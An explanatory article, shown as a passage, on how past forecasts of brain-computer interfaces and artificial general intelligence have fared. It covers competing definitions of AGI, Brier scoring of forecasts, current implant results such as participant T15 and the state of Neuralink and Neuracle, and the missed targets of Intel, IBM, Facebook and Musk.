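# Forecasts of brain-controlled computing and artificial general intelligence, and how they have fared

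## What exactly is being dated, and how is a forecast scored?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Since 1960, engineers, futurists and panels of experts have predicted when people will run their computers directly from brain signals and when machines will match or exceed human intelligence. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and others are decades away. These forecasts are hard to check because "brain control" and "AGI" each cover several different achievements, and because forecasters differ in how much certainty they attach to a year.

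### Brain control of a computer

Jacques Vidal coined the term brain-computer interface (BCI) in 1973. *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dates the definition in general use today to 2012. Under that definition, a BCI records activity in the central nervous system and translates it into an artificial output that replaces, restores, enhances, supplements or improves the system's natural outputs, muscle movement and hormones. A headband that only records brain waves is therefore not a BCI.

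*Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes how such a system works. Sensors on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it pick up a signal. Software cleans the signal and looks for a feature that the user can change at will. One such feature is a rhythm over the movement area of the brain, which weakens about two seconds before a person moves a limb and also when the person only imagines moving it. The software then translates the change into a command, such as "cursor up", and the user watches the result and adjusts. Chen and colleagues stress that the system cannot recognise just any intention, a limit that the phrase "thought control" hides. The user has to perform a mental task the designers chose beforehand, or attend to a stimulus they supply.

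Forecasts of brain control concern one of three thresholds. Medical use means the interface serves people with paralysis. The 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, covers devices meant to restore lost movement or sensation in people with paralysis or amputation. Consumer use means healthy people choose the interface over a keyboard or a touchscreen. This is a harder test in one respect, because a slow interface may greatly help a person who cannot move their hands but is no help to a person who can type. Cognitive extension means the interface adds to what its user can think. The closest category in Chen and colleagues' account is "enhancement", but their example, a better capacity for sustained attention, is more modest than what many futurists have in mind.

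The choice of threshold can move a date by years, even within one person's plans. According to Entrepreneur, Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink was then new, was aiming in 2017 for a product for certain severe brain injuries in about four years (about 2021) and expected something usable by people without a disability in eight to 10 years (2025–2027). His larger aim, a "symbiosis" of humans with AI, lay beyond both. Even the earlier date does not quite match medical use as defined above, because Musk's examples were stroke, cancer lesions and congenital damage, which need not involve paralysis.

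Reliability matters as much as the choice of user. A practical cognitive control interface lets a person run a computer by neural signals reliably enough for everyday use, without an expert present, so an interface that works in a laboratory while engineers adjust it is only a demonstration. Regulators care about this difference too. The FDA recommends that clinical studies take place in people's homes and that they also assess the caregiver's performance if the patient needs a caregiver to use the device, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA finalizes 'leapfrog' guidance on use of thought-controlled tech in paralysis patients*.

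### What counts as AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That definition doesn't specify which people or which tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions and found that they disagree on such points as whether physical work counts and whether the machine must be able to learn new tasks. In their own scheme, a system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile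 and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it only as "generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published that year put less weight on AGI than the charter did. A date for AGI from someone at OpenAI therefore needs its own definition.

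Psychologists' tests of human ability are another way to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Equal weighting is a choice, and it means a system could score 90% without being able to store any. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation, so it cannot settle a forecast about jobs.

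Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. It also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. Respondents dated FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, although the two look almost identical.

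Other researchers use the label HLMI for something easier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) sets the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI timelines in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, suggested 95% of occupations, done at the level of the median worker and at up to 10,000 times that worker's cost. A machine that met his definition could be far too expensive to meet Grace and colleagues' definition. The last few per cent of tasks might also take longer to automate than all the rest.

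Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields, though here too definitions vary. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes it as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, "Superhuman", as requiring performance above all humans. Neither definition requires a wide margin, so a system that only just beat every human expert would meet both but might not be "far better".

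Suppose someone in 2013 had predicted "AGI by the end of 2023" without defining AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots were already AGI, because they could discuss almost anything and handle a wide range of tasks in several languages. On that view the forecast came true. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots "Emerging", one level below "Competent", so the forecast failed if AGI meant human-level skill at most tasks. It failed by a wider margin on OpenAI's labour test, which Morris and colleagues match to a higher level, "Virtuoso".

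Definitions of AGI continued to conflict as the systems improved. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. The result under the economic definitions was undetermined because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement but does not measure it.

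### Dates, medians, distributions and targets

When a forecaster says only "AGI by 2026", the listener cannot tell whether the forecaster is nearly certain or is giving a best guess.

A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. It can also mean the middle answer in a group of forecasts. Muehlhauser reports a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of highly cited AI scientists, who gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to do most human professions. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The mean answer to the 50% question was 2072, because a few very late answers can raise the mean well above the median. A headline that "experts expect it in 2050" leaves out the 46 years between the median answers for 10% and 90%.

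A full probability distribution preserves that spread. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The form of the question affected the answers. People put the 50% point 17 years away when they were given probabilities and supplied the years, but 34 years away when they were given years and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weighted the two equally.

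Many forecasts are conditional. The HLMI question included the assumption that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", which the FAOL question did not. Musk's forecast of eight to 10 years for healthy users depended heavily, Fortune (2017) reported, on the timing of regulatory approval and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities. If a condition is not met, the forecast lapses rather than being shown wrong. Forecasters can use this to excuse a wrong forecast, so it matters whether they stated the condition beforehand.

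A company target, such as "We are aiming to bring something to market" in four years, describes a plan. The speaker has some control over the outcome and good reasons to sound confident in front of investors and recruits. We can check whether the company delivered, but we can't tell from the target how likely its managers privately thought that was.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was, provided the forecast has a probability, a deadline and a clear outcome. It is the squared difference between the probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

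The table compares two hypothetical forecasters in 2006, one who gives AGI by the end of 2026 a 50% chance and one who gives it 10%. The last row adds a third, who gives only a date, with no probability, and means it literally.

| Chance given to AGI by 2026 | Score if it has not arrived | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| 10% | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
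| 100% | (1 − 0)² = 1 | (1 − 1)² = 0 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so announcing q gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by announcing 10%, 0.10 by announcing 0%, and 0.25 by announcing 50%.

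As the first row shows, a forecast scores 0.25 at its own median year whether or not the event has happened, so this measure can't distinguish a good median date from a bad one. Judging median dates requires many of them, on different questions, to see whether about half the events happened on time. A single score is also not enough to judge the 10% forecaster, who might score 0.81 and still have been right to say 10%, because events with a one-in-ten chance sometimes happen. Weather forecasters can average their scores over thousands of days, but AGI will arrive at most once.

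The definition of AGI determines which column applies. A judge who accepts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view that AGI is already here scores a 10% forecast at 0.81, while one who requires high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and finds it unmet scores the same forecast at 0.01.

### Pending forecasts and famous misses

A forecast is pending when its deadline has not passed and the event has not happened. It can't be scored yet, but time passing without the event is already evidence. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the 10% chance that Grace and colleagues gave to the years up to then is eliminated, and the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%, unless other news raises it. Waiting also helps in choosing between forecasters. Suppose the two forecasters from 2006 also each gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2080. The cautious one gave a 90% chance that 2026 would end without AGI,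 and the bolder one gave 50%. If it does, a reader who began by trusting them equally should then favour the cautious one by 64% to 36%.

Collections of famous wrong predictions are weak evidence of how often forecasts fail, because people repeat the notorious misses and nobody counts the dull or sensible forecasts. Twenty notorious misses could come from 25 forecasts, with a hit rate of at most 20%, or from 400, with a hit rate as high as 95%. A survey of computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, in which almost all participants put human-level computing more than 20 years away, makes a poor anecdote and rarely appears in these collections. Muehlhauser found other biases in the surviving record. Forecasts with shorter timelines are published more often, and about 70% of the individual forecasts in one large collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a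 close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

The arrival of AGI is also a one-off event. Until it happens, every forecast date that has passed is a miss and every later date is unresolved, so a tally shows no hits, however good the forecasters were.

The fairest rule is to judge each forecast by the definition, users, conditions and year its author gave, not by a stricter or looser definition that someone else proposed later. A forecast "by 2026" stays open until the last day of December 2026. Often the wording is too imprecise to apply this rule. Muehlhauser complained that forecasts of HLMI rarely specify what level of ability they refer to, and a forecast that promised only that computers would "think" or that people would "merge" with machines is too vague to judge.

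## How well can people control computers with brain signals today?

Several dozen people with paralysis have controlled computers through electrodes in or near their brains. One of them, a man who can no longer speak clearly, has used such a system at home for most of two years and produces text at about a third of conversational speed. No company appears to sell a long-term implant for controlling a computer, although one in China sells an implant that moves a glove.

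### From electrode to command

The man, whom researchers call T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his system in enough detail to follow a signal all the way through it.

In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of T15's brain that controls the muscles used in speech. Wires run from the arrays to connectors on his skull and from there to a cart of computers. The equipment samples the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second.

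Software then reduces this stream to two numbers per electrode, called features. It counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which suggests that a nearby nerve cell has fired, and it measures the signal's power at the frequencies where firing shows up. The speech decoder receives 512 such numbers every 20 milliseconds.

The speech decoder is a neural network trained on sentences T15 had already tried to say. Every 80 milliseconds, it estimates the probability of each of the 39 sounds of American English. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the word sequence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary usage, so some of the accuracy comes from the predictability of English. Two more decoders use the same electrodes to move a cursor and click when T15 imagines moving his right hand.

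He sees each word appear as he tries to speak. When he stops, the software revises the whole sentence, which typically takes 1.8 seconds. He can then correct it with the cursor or, using the system's eye tracker, by looking at buttons on the screen. Feedback matters even more for the cursor, because a user who sees the pointer drifting can correct it mid-movement.

The last step is recalibration, because the same intention produces slightly different signals from one day to the next and a decoder that never changes can lose accuracy. Many earlier systems needed frequent recalibration. T15's speech software instead adjusts the decoder in the background as he talks, and keeps a new version only if it scores better on sentences held back for testing. The cursor still takes about nine minutes of calibration a day, down from 17 with an older decoder.

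### Where the electrodes sit

Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull and skin weaken and blur the brain's electrical activity before it reaches them. The electrodes pick up the combined rhythms of very large groups of cells. People can spell fairly quickly with a scalp system by looking at letters that flicker at different rates, but this requires good eye control, and a person with good eye control could use an eye tracker instead.

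Claims that software can read sentences from scalp recordings need particular care because they can refer to different tasks. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between picking the right answer from a list of candidates, reconstructing the gist of a passage, and transcribing its exact words. All three put text on a screen, but only transcription could replace a keyboard.

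Electrodes on the brain's surface give a stronger and sharper signal but require surgery. The American company Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that surgeons can slide through a slit less than a millimetre wide and later remove, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears Precision Neuroscience’s minimally invasive brain-computer interface implant*. Decoders that use surface signals may also need less recalibration. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) cites one participant who controlled computer applications for three months without retraining the decoder. But the decoder only had to tell a set of commands apart, which is much easier than transcribing free speech.

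A third approach avoids opening the skull. The Stentrode, made by the New York company Synchron, is a mesh tube that doctors insert through the jugular vein and guide by catheter to a blood vessel beside the brain's movement area. The vessel wall separates the electrodes from the brain, and they can be placed only where there is a suitable vessel. Participants in Synchron's COMMAND trial could point and click. None of the six had a serious device-related complication in the brain or blood vessels within a year, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. Six people are too few to show that the device is safe. If a complication affected one patient in three, there would still be about a 9% chance that none of the six had it.

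Electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are close enough to individual nerve cells to record them, and have produced the best results for cursors, typing and speech. They also carry the most obvious risks. In People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*, Wang Yujing says these include opening the skull and the long-term reaction of brain tissue. She is a product director at Neuracle, which sells a rival device that stays outside the brain's outer membrane, but the risks are real. In 2024, several electrode threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, within weeks, and he lost control of the cursor until the company changed its software. T15's implant has held up better, with more than 90% of the electrodes in each array still detecting nerve cells firing after 19 months.

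Wristbands that read muscle signals are closely related to all these devices. When someone moves or tenses a finger, the brain sends a command through the spinal cord to muscles in the forearm, and electrodes on the wrist detect the muscles' electrical activity. The signal is strong and the user needs no surgery. Meta has sold such a band with its Ray-Ban Display glasses since September 2025. These wristbands are not BCIs, because they record from muscles, and Yang and colleagues leave them out of their survey. They also need a working connection between brain and forearm, which many people with paralysis have lost.

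### Measuring speed in bits

Words per minute is a natural measure for typing and speech but not for moving a cursor, so researchers also use bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a user selects among N options and the computer picks the intended one with probability P, the usual formula for the bits in each selection is:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

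The first term is the information in a perfect selection, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. With 26 letters and 90% accuracy, the terms are 4.70, −0.14 and −0.80, which add up to about 3.77 bits per selection. A user who makes 20 selections a minute transmits about 75 bits a minute, or 1.3 bits a second. If the computer picked letters at random, P would be 1/26 and B would be zero.

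This rate overstates how fast people can write with an error-prone speller, because they have to fix their mistakes. If deleting each wrong letter takes one extra selection, and deletions go wrong as often as letters do, a user making 20 selections a minute at 90% accuracy writes only 16 correct letters a minute, or about three words.

The formula also assumes that all options are equally likely, which is badly wrong for language. T15 averages 56 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000. If all those words were equally likely and the decoder made no errors, that would be nearly 16 bits a second. Neuralink says able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a dossier on the company's announcements. But T15 does not really transmit more information than a mouse user, because much of any sentence is predictable from the rest. Words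 per minute and the share of words that are wrong are fairer measures for speech. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts typing on a smartphone at 36 words a minute and natural conversation at 160.

The Texas company Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds in its *Clinical Study*, from tests made over 10 months after implantation. The company's first long-term implant in a person dates from June 2026, so the figure can't come from a trial participant. It indicates how much the device can record and transmit rather than what a person can do with it, so it should be kept separate from results for people using implants.

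### Cursors, typing and speech

T15 averaged 2.90 bits a second with the implant when selecting squares on a 14-by-14 grid. A correct choice among 196 squares carries 7.6 bits, so this is roughly one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. With the eye tracker he averaged 0.80 bits a second on the same grid. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 bits a second against the implant's 1.67. The implant was therefore better for small targets, such as the links and menus of an ordinary computer screen, but the eye tracker was better for large buttons, and in daily life he mostly used it.

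Neuralink claims much higher speeds than T15's average of 2.90 bits a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that several Neuralink participants had reached the mouse range of 8 to 10 bits a second, and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. These figures are the company's own, and reaching a speed is easier than averaging it. Neuralink has submitted a paper on its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*, but the record speeds come from the company's January 2026 review, by which time it had 21 participants. Even so, the field has advanced considerably since 2006, when John Donoghue's team at Brown University reported that Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, could move a cursor and open email with an implant.

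The best published typing results are also from 2026. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that turns attempted finger movements into keystrokes on a standard keyboard. Two people tried it where they lived. The faster, a man with a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). The other, who has ALS, reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia (2026). Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

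Much of the faster typist's speed came from practice. He began at 30 to 40 characters a minute, and *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* notes that the decoder's design stayed the same while he improved. The researchers recalibrated it daily only to correct for drift. His accuracy hardly changed as he sped up, much as happens when an able-bodied person learns to type. A speed measured in a user's first week may therefore be lower than the interface allows.

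A man with a spinal cord injury set the earlier record by attempting to write letters by hand. A computer recognised them from his brain signals at 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* reports that his accuracy was 94.1%, or 99% with automatic correction. The same review describes a person who typed 27 correct characters a minute by moving a cursor and clicking, and another, with late-stage ALS and a surface implant, who averaged two letters a minute after 28 weeks. Neuralink says some of its users have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. If they made few errors, that would be nearly double the speed of Jude and colleagues' faster participant.

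Attempted speech is faster still. Two trials published in 2023 reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 words a minute with one of 125,000. T15's average of 56 is lower, but it covers 183,060 sentences of everyday use. He used the system on 364 of the 397 days after his carers got permission to set it up without a researcher present. Setup takes them about 20 minutes, and he can then use it for up to 19 hours without further help.

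Card and colleagues also asked T15 to rate every sentence strictly. The decoder got 53.3% completely right at the first attempt, and he corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. The higher figure of 99.2% of words correct comes from sessions in which he repeated sentences shown on a screen. In such tests, he exceeded 99% accuracy at about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. His everyday speed should not be combined with his best test accuracy, because they were measured in different settings.

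T15's brain-controlled system is about eight times as fast as his other options, a mouse controlled by head movements (6.3 words a minute) and expert interpreters of his speech (6.8). He kept a full-time job while using it. But these results come from one man. The system also needs wires through his skin and a cart of computers too bulky to take out of the house, and it decodes words he tries to say, not silent thoughts.

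### What is on sale and what is still in trials

China's drug and device regulator approved Neuracle's NEO implant on 13 March 2026 (Anews, *China approves 1st implantable brain-computer interface device*, 2026). Chinese reports call it the first invasive BCI on any market. Its electrodes rest outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and it drives an air-powered glove that helps the user grasp objects. The approval covers people aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury in the neck, at least a year after diagnosis, who can't grasp but can still partly move their upper arms (ECNS, *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device*, 2026). All the trial participants improved to some degree, and patients can use the system at home about a month after surgery, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*. A second Chinese device for hand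 movement, from the Shanghai company NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July (Qi, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, 2026).

In the United States, Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the large study the agency requires before it will consider a device for sale. The trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices with the implant and whether it is safe and reliable over time, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The FDA's approval covers only the trial. Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026) notes that the implant remains experimental and that even a successful trial would not automatically bring permission to sell it. The company did not announce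 how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

Synchron, once a strong candidate to reach the market early, paused trials of its second-generation, wireless implant the same month. It did so because the lead that carries signals to the implanted electronics performed poorly, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). The company said it had found no safety problem and had made the decision itself, without an order from the FDA.

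Paradromics is at an earlier stage. Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, now uses the implant to speak through a synthetic voice, send texts and make calls, and that the FDA let the company recruit nationwide in the autumn. Precision Neuroscience has had FDA clearance since 2025, but only for use of up to 30 days, for purposes such as mapping the brain during surgery. Precision Neuroscience (2026) reports that surgeons have placed its film in almost 100 patients and that its long-term implant study has not yet started.

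| Device | Position of electrodes | People so far | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle) | Outside the brain's membrane | 36 trial procedures by March | On sale in China, drives a glove |
| N1 (Neuralink) | In the cortex | More than 30 | FDA allows a pivotal trial |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | In a blood vessel | 10 with the first version, some with the second | Trial recruitment on hold |
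| Connexus (Paradromics) | In the cortex | At least 1 | Early feasibility trial |
| Layer 7 (Precision Neuroscience) | On the brain's surface | Almost 100, for short periods | FDA clearance for up to 30 days |
| Wristband (Meta) | On the skin of the wrist | No implant | On sale, reads muscles |

The table adds up to at least 77 people, not counting Precision's short-term patients. University trials add more. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found 29 cases in 15 studies of implants in the cortex, although some people may appear in more than one study. Probably around 100 people worldwide have therefore had a long-term implant of this kind, and more than a third of them received NEO, which does not run a computer. These totals are cumulative, so fewer people have a working implant today.

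### Which thresholds have been reached

Brain-computer interfaces are in medical use, but only by a small group of patients, and they are not yet an ordinary treatment. People with paralysis benefit from them every day, and in China some can get one outside a trial. Implants that run a computer, however, are available only to people who qualify for a trial. T15's system comes close to the full standard of a practical cognitive control interface, since he runs his computer with it for hours at a time without an expert present. Neuralink's implant has no wires through the skin, and its first three participants used it independently for an average of 6.5 hours a day in one month, according to company figures in The Debrief.

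Consumer use has not begun. The trials described here enrolled people with paralysis or severe loss of speech, and their results would offer little to a healthy person. The best published typing speed is 22 words a minute, compared with 36 on a phone, and T15's speech system is about a third as fast as talking. If Neuralink's cursor speeds are confirmed, some implants already match a mouse, but a healthy person would need a much larger advantage to accept brain surgery. The closest consumer product is Meta's wristband, which healthy people buy to control a device without a keyboard or touchscreen, but it reads muscle signals and so doesn't fulfill a forecast about brain signals.

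The trials measured how well people could carry out intentions they already had, such as moving a pointer or saying a sentence. They did not test whether an implant improved memory or reasoning, so the results provide no evidence of cognitive extension. The language model in T15's system supplies words that the brain signals leave uncertain, but it does this to recover the sentence he meant, much as autocorrect does on a phone.

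## Were the dates given for brain control of computers met?

Between 2009 and 2019, Intel, IBM, Facebook, Elon Musk and a start-up called CTRL-labs made public forecasts about brain control of computers. Of the deadlines that have passed, only one, set by IBM, was clearly met, and IBM's promise was worded so loosely that it could hardly fail.

### Intel: implants instead of keyboards by 2020

In November 2009, researchers at Intel's Pittsburgh laboratory described a future in which ordinary customers would control computers, televisions and phones with sensors in their brains. By 2020, people would no longer need a keyboard or mouse, according to the report in CIO. This is a demanding standard for consumer use, because the implant had to replace the keyboard for people who could already type.

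The 2020 date may have come partly from the reporter, since it appears in none of the researchers' quoted remarks. Andrew Chien, who directed future technologies research at Intel, said that a lot had to happen first but that implants were "well within the scope of possibility". His colleague Dean Pomerleau said that people might "eventually" accept them. Edwards (2009), in *Intel wants a chip implant in your brain*, reported that Pomerleau expected people to be willing to have an implant "within the next decade or so". Popular Science's *Intel Wants Brain Implants in Its Customers’ Heads by 2020* gave 2020 as the laboratory's target for developing the device.

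Pomerleau based his technical argument on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. His team had found that different people show similar patterns when they think of the same word or picture. If a computer could recognise specific words this way, he reasoned, a person could "mentally type". He thought a headset was close and a small implant would follow. He also expected people to tire of taking a device out of a pocket. Chien added that 20 years earlier nobody would have wanted to carry a computer all day.

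Neither argument supports a date. An fMRI scanner fills a room, and finding a pattern with one doesn't show that a small implant could detect it. The implants that now produce text rely on attempted speech or movement instead. Chien's comparison with portable computers leaves out the surgery that implants require. The forecast failed in 2020, and six years later healthy people still cannot buy such an implant.

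### IBM: mind reading within five years

In December 2011 IBM published five predictions for the next five years, one of them under the heading "Mind reading is no longer science fiction". IBM (2011) invited readers to imagine phoning someone just by thinking about it. But under that heading IBM gave a deadline only for a much smaller advance, "early applications of this technology in the gaming and entertainment industry". It added that doctors "could" use the technology to test brain patterns and possibly to help stroke patients recover. Similarly, under a heading that said the digital divide would "cease to exist", IBM predicted only that the gap would narrow.

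Kevin Brown (2011), who worked on emerging technologies at IBM, explained his optimism in a blog post. He had tried Emotiv's EPOC headset with a colleague who could communicate only with his eyes after a stroke. After eight seconds of training, the colleague could move a cube on a computer screen. Brown thought the headset was already cheap and portable enough for consumers and mainly needed good applications. He imagined that by 2017 he would wear one all day, perhaps inside a baseball cap, and that when he wondered about the traffic on the way home, the answer would appear.

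IBM's official prediction came true, but it required almost no progress, because people could already move a cube with a headset in 2011. Brown's cap did not arrive. He expected the sensors to shrink and to detect "a finer range of thought patterns", but the second was much harder. A headset needs to detect only one trained command to move a cube, but to answer a question about traffic it would have to distinguish that question from thousands of other possible sentences. Brown also noticed that the headset took a great deal of concentration to use, a serious drawback in a device meant to be easier than a phone.

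### Facebook: 100 words a minute without surgery

At Facebook's developer conference in April 2017, Regina Dugan, who ran the company's research division Building 8, announced plans for a system that would let people type 100 words a minute straight from the brain. It would need no implant and would arrive within "a few years' time", according to IoT World Today's *Facebook Envisions Using Brain Waves to Type Words* (2017). Road to VR's *Facebook is Researching Brain-Computer Interfaces, “Just the Kind of Interface AR Needs”* reported that Facebook intended it for everyone, not only disabled people. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook wants you to type using your thoughts alone* (2017) reported that Dugan had a team of 60 scientists but that a product was "still a ways off".

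The company's blog described 100 words a minute as five times faster than typing on a smartphone (International Business Times' *Facebook F8 Conference* quotes the passage). Researchers now put smartphone typing at 36 words a minute, which would make 100 words a minute a little under three times as fast.

Dugan reasoned from the fact that speech is faster than typing. The system would pick up only words a person had already decided to say, as the brain sent them to its speech areas. Facebook tried this with near-infrared light, which can measure blood oxygen from outside the head. It also funded research on implants at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to learn whether 100 words a minute was possible and which signals it would require.

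In 2019 Mark Chevillet, Facebook's research director for the project, called the UCSF results a "proof of concept" for silent speech (Fortune (2019)). That description was generous, because the volunteers had been speaking aloud and the software recognised only a small set of words and phrases.

Facebook announced in *BCI milestone* (July 2021) that it was no longer trying to build a silent, non-invasive speech interface and would work on wristbands instead, because they had "a nearer-term path to market". It also reported a medical success at UCSF, where electrodes on the brain's surface enabled a man who had lost his speech after a series of strokes to produce words on a screen by trying to say them. Facebook had no interest in selling implants. Chevillet said that consumer applications still had "a very long way to go", according to Gizmodo.

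Facebook did not blame the light sensors, but their slow signal was an obvious weakness. Blood oxygen rises and falls over several seconds, while a person typing 100 words a minute produces a new word every 0.6 seconds. Implants have not been shown to reach Facebook's target speed either. One participant in Neuralink's speech trial managed 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% errors, according to company figures in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026).

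### Musk: patients by 2021, healthy users by 2027

In an interview with the blogger Tim Urban, published in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, Musk set a target of about 2021 for a product for certain brain injuries. *Thought experiments* (Palmer, 2018), a report for The Economist, gives the same year and repeats Musk's estimate of 2025 to 2027 for healthy users.

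The case for both dates was that the remaining problems were engineering problems. Flip Sabes, a co-founder of Neuralink, argued that a computer can decode signals from the brain without anyone understanding how the brain produces them. Machine learning would do much of the decoding, and Musk wanted an automated machine to do the surgery, as in laser eye surgery. He also thought the matter was urgent, because people needed a fast connection to computers before AI far surpassed them, but urgency didn't make four years a realistic schedule. Urban himself wrote that the field still lacked its equivalent of the computer chip.

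Neuralink missed Musk's target date for its first human implant. In December 2021 he hoped to reach the first humans in 2022, subject to FDA approval (Fortune), but the FDA rejected the company's application that year, according to Reuters' *Musk* (2025). In December 2022 he promised human implants in six months (Fortune, 2022), but the first operation did not take place until January 2024.

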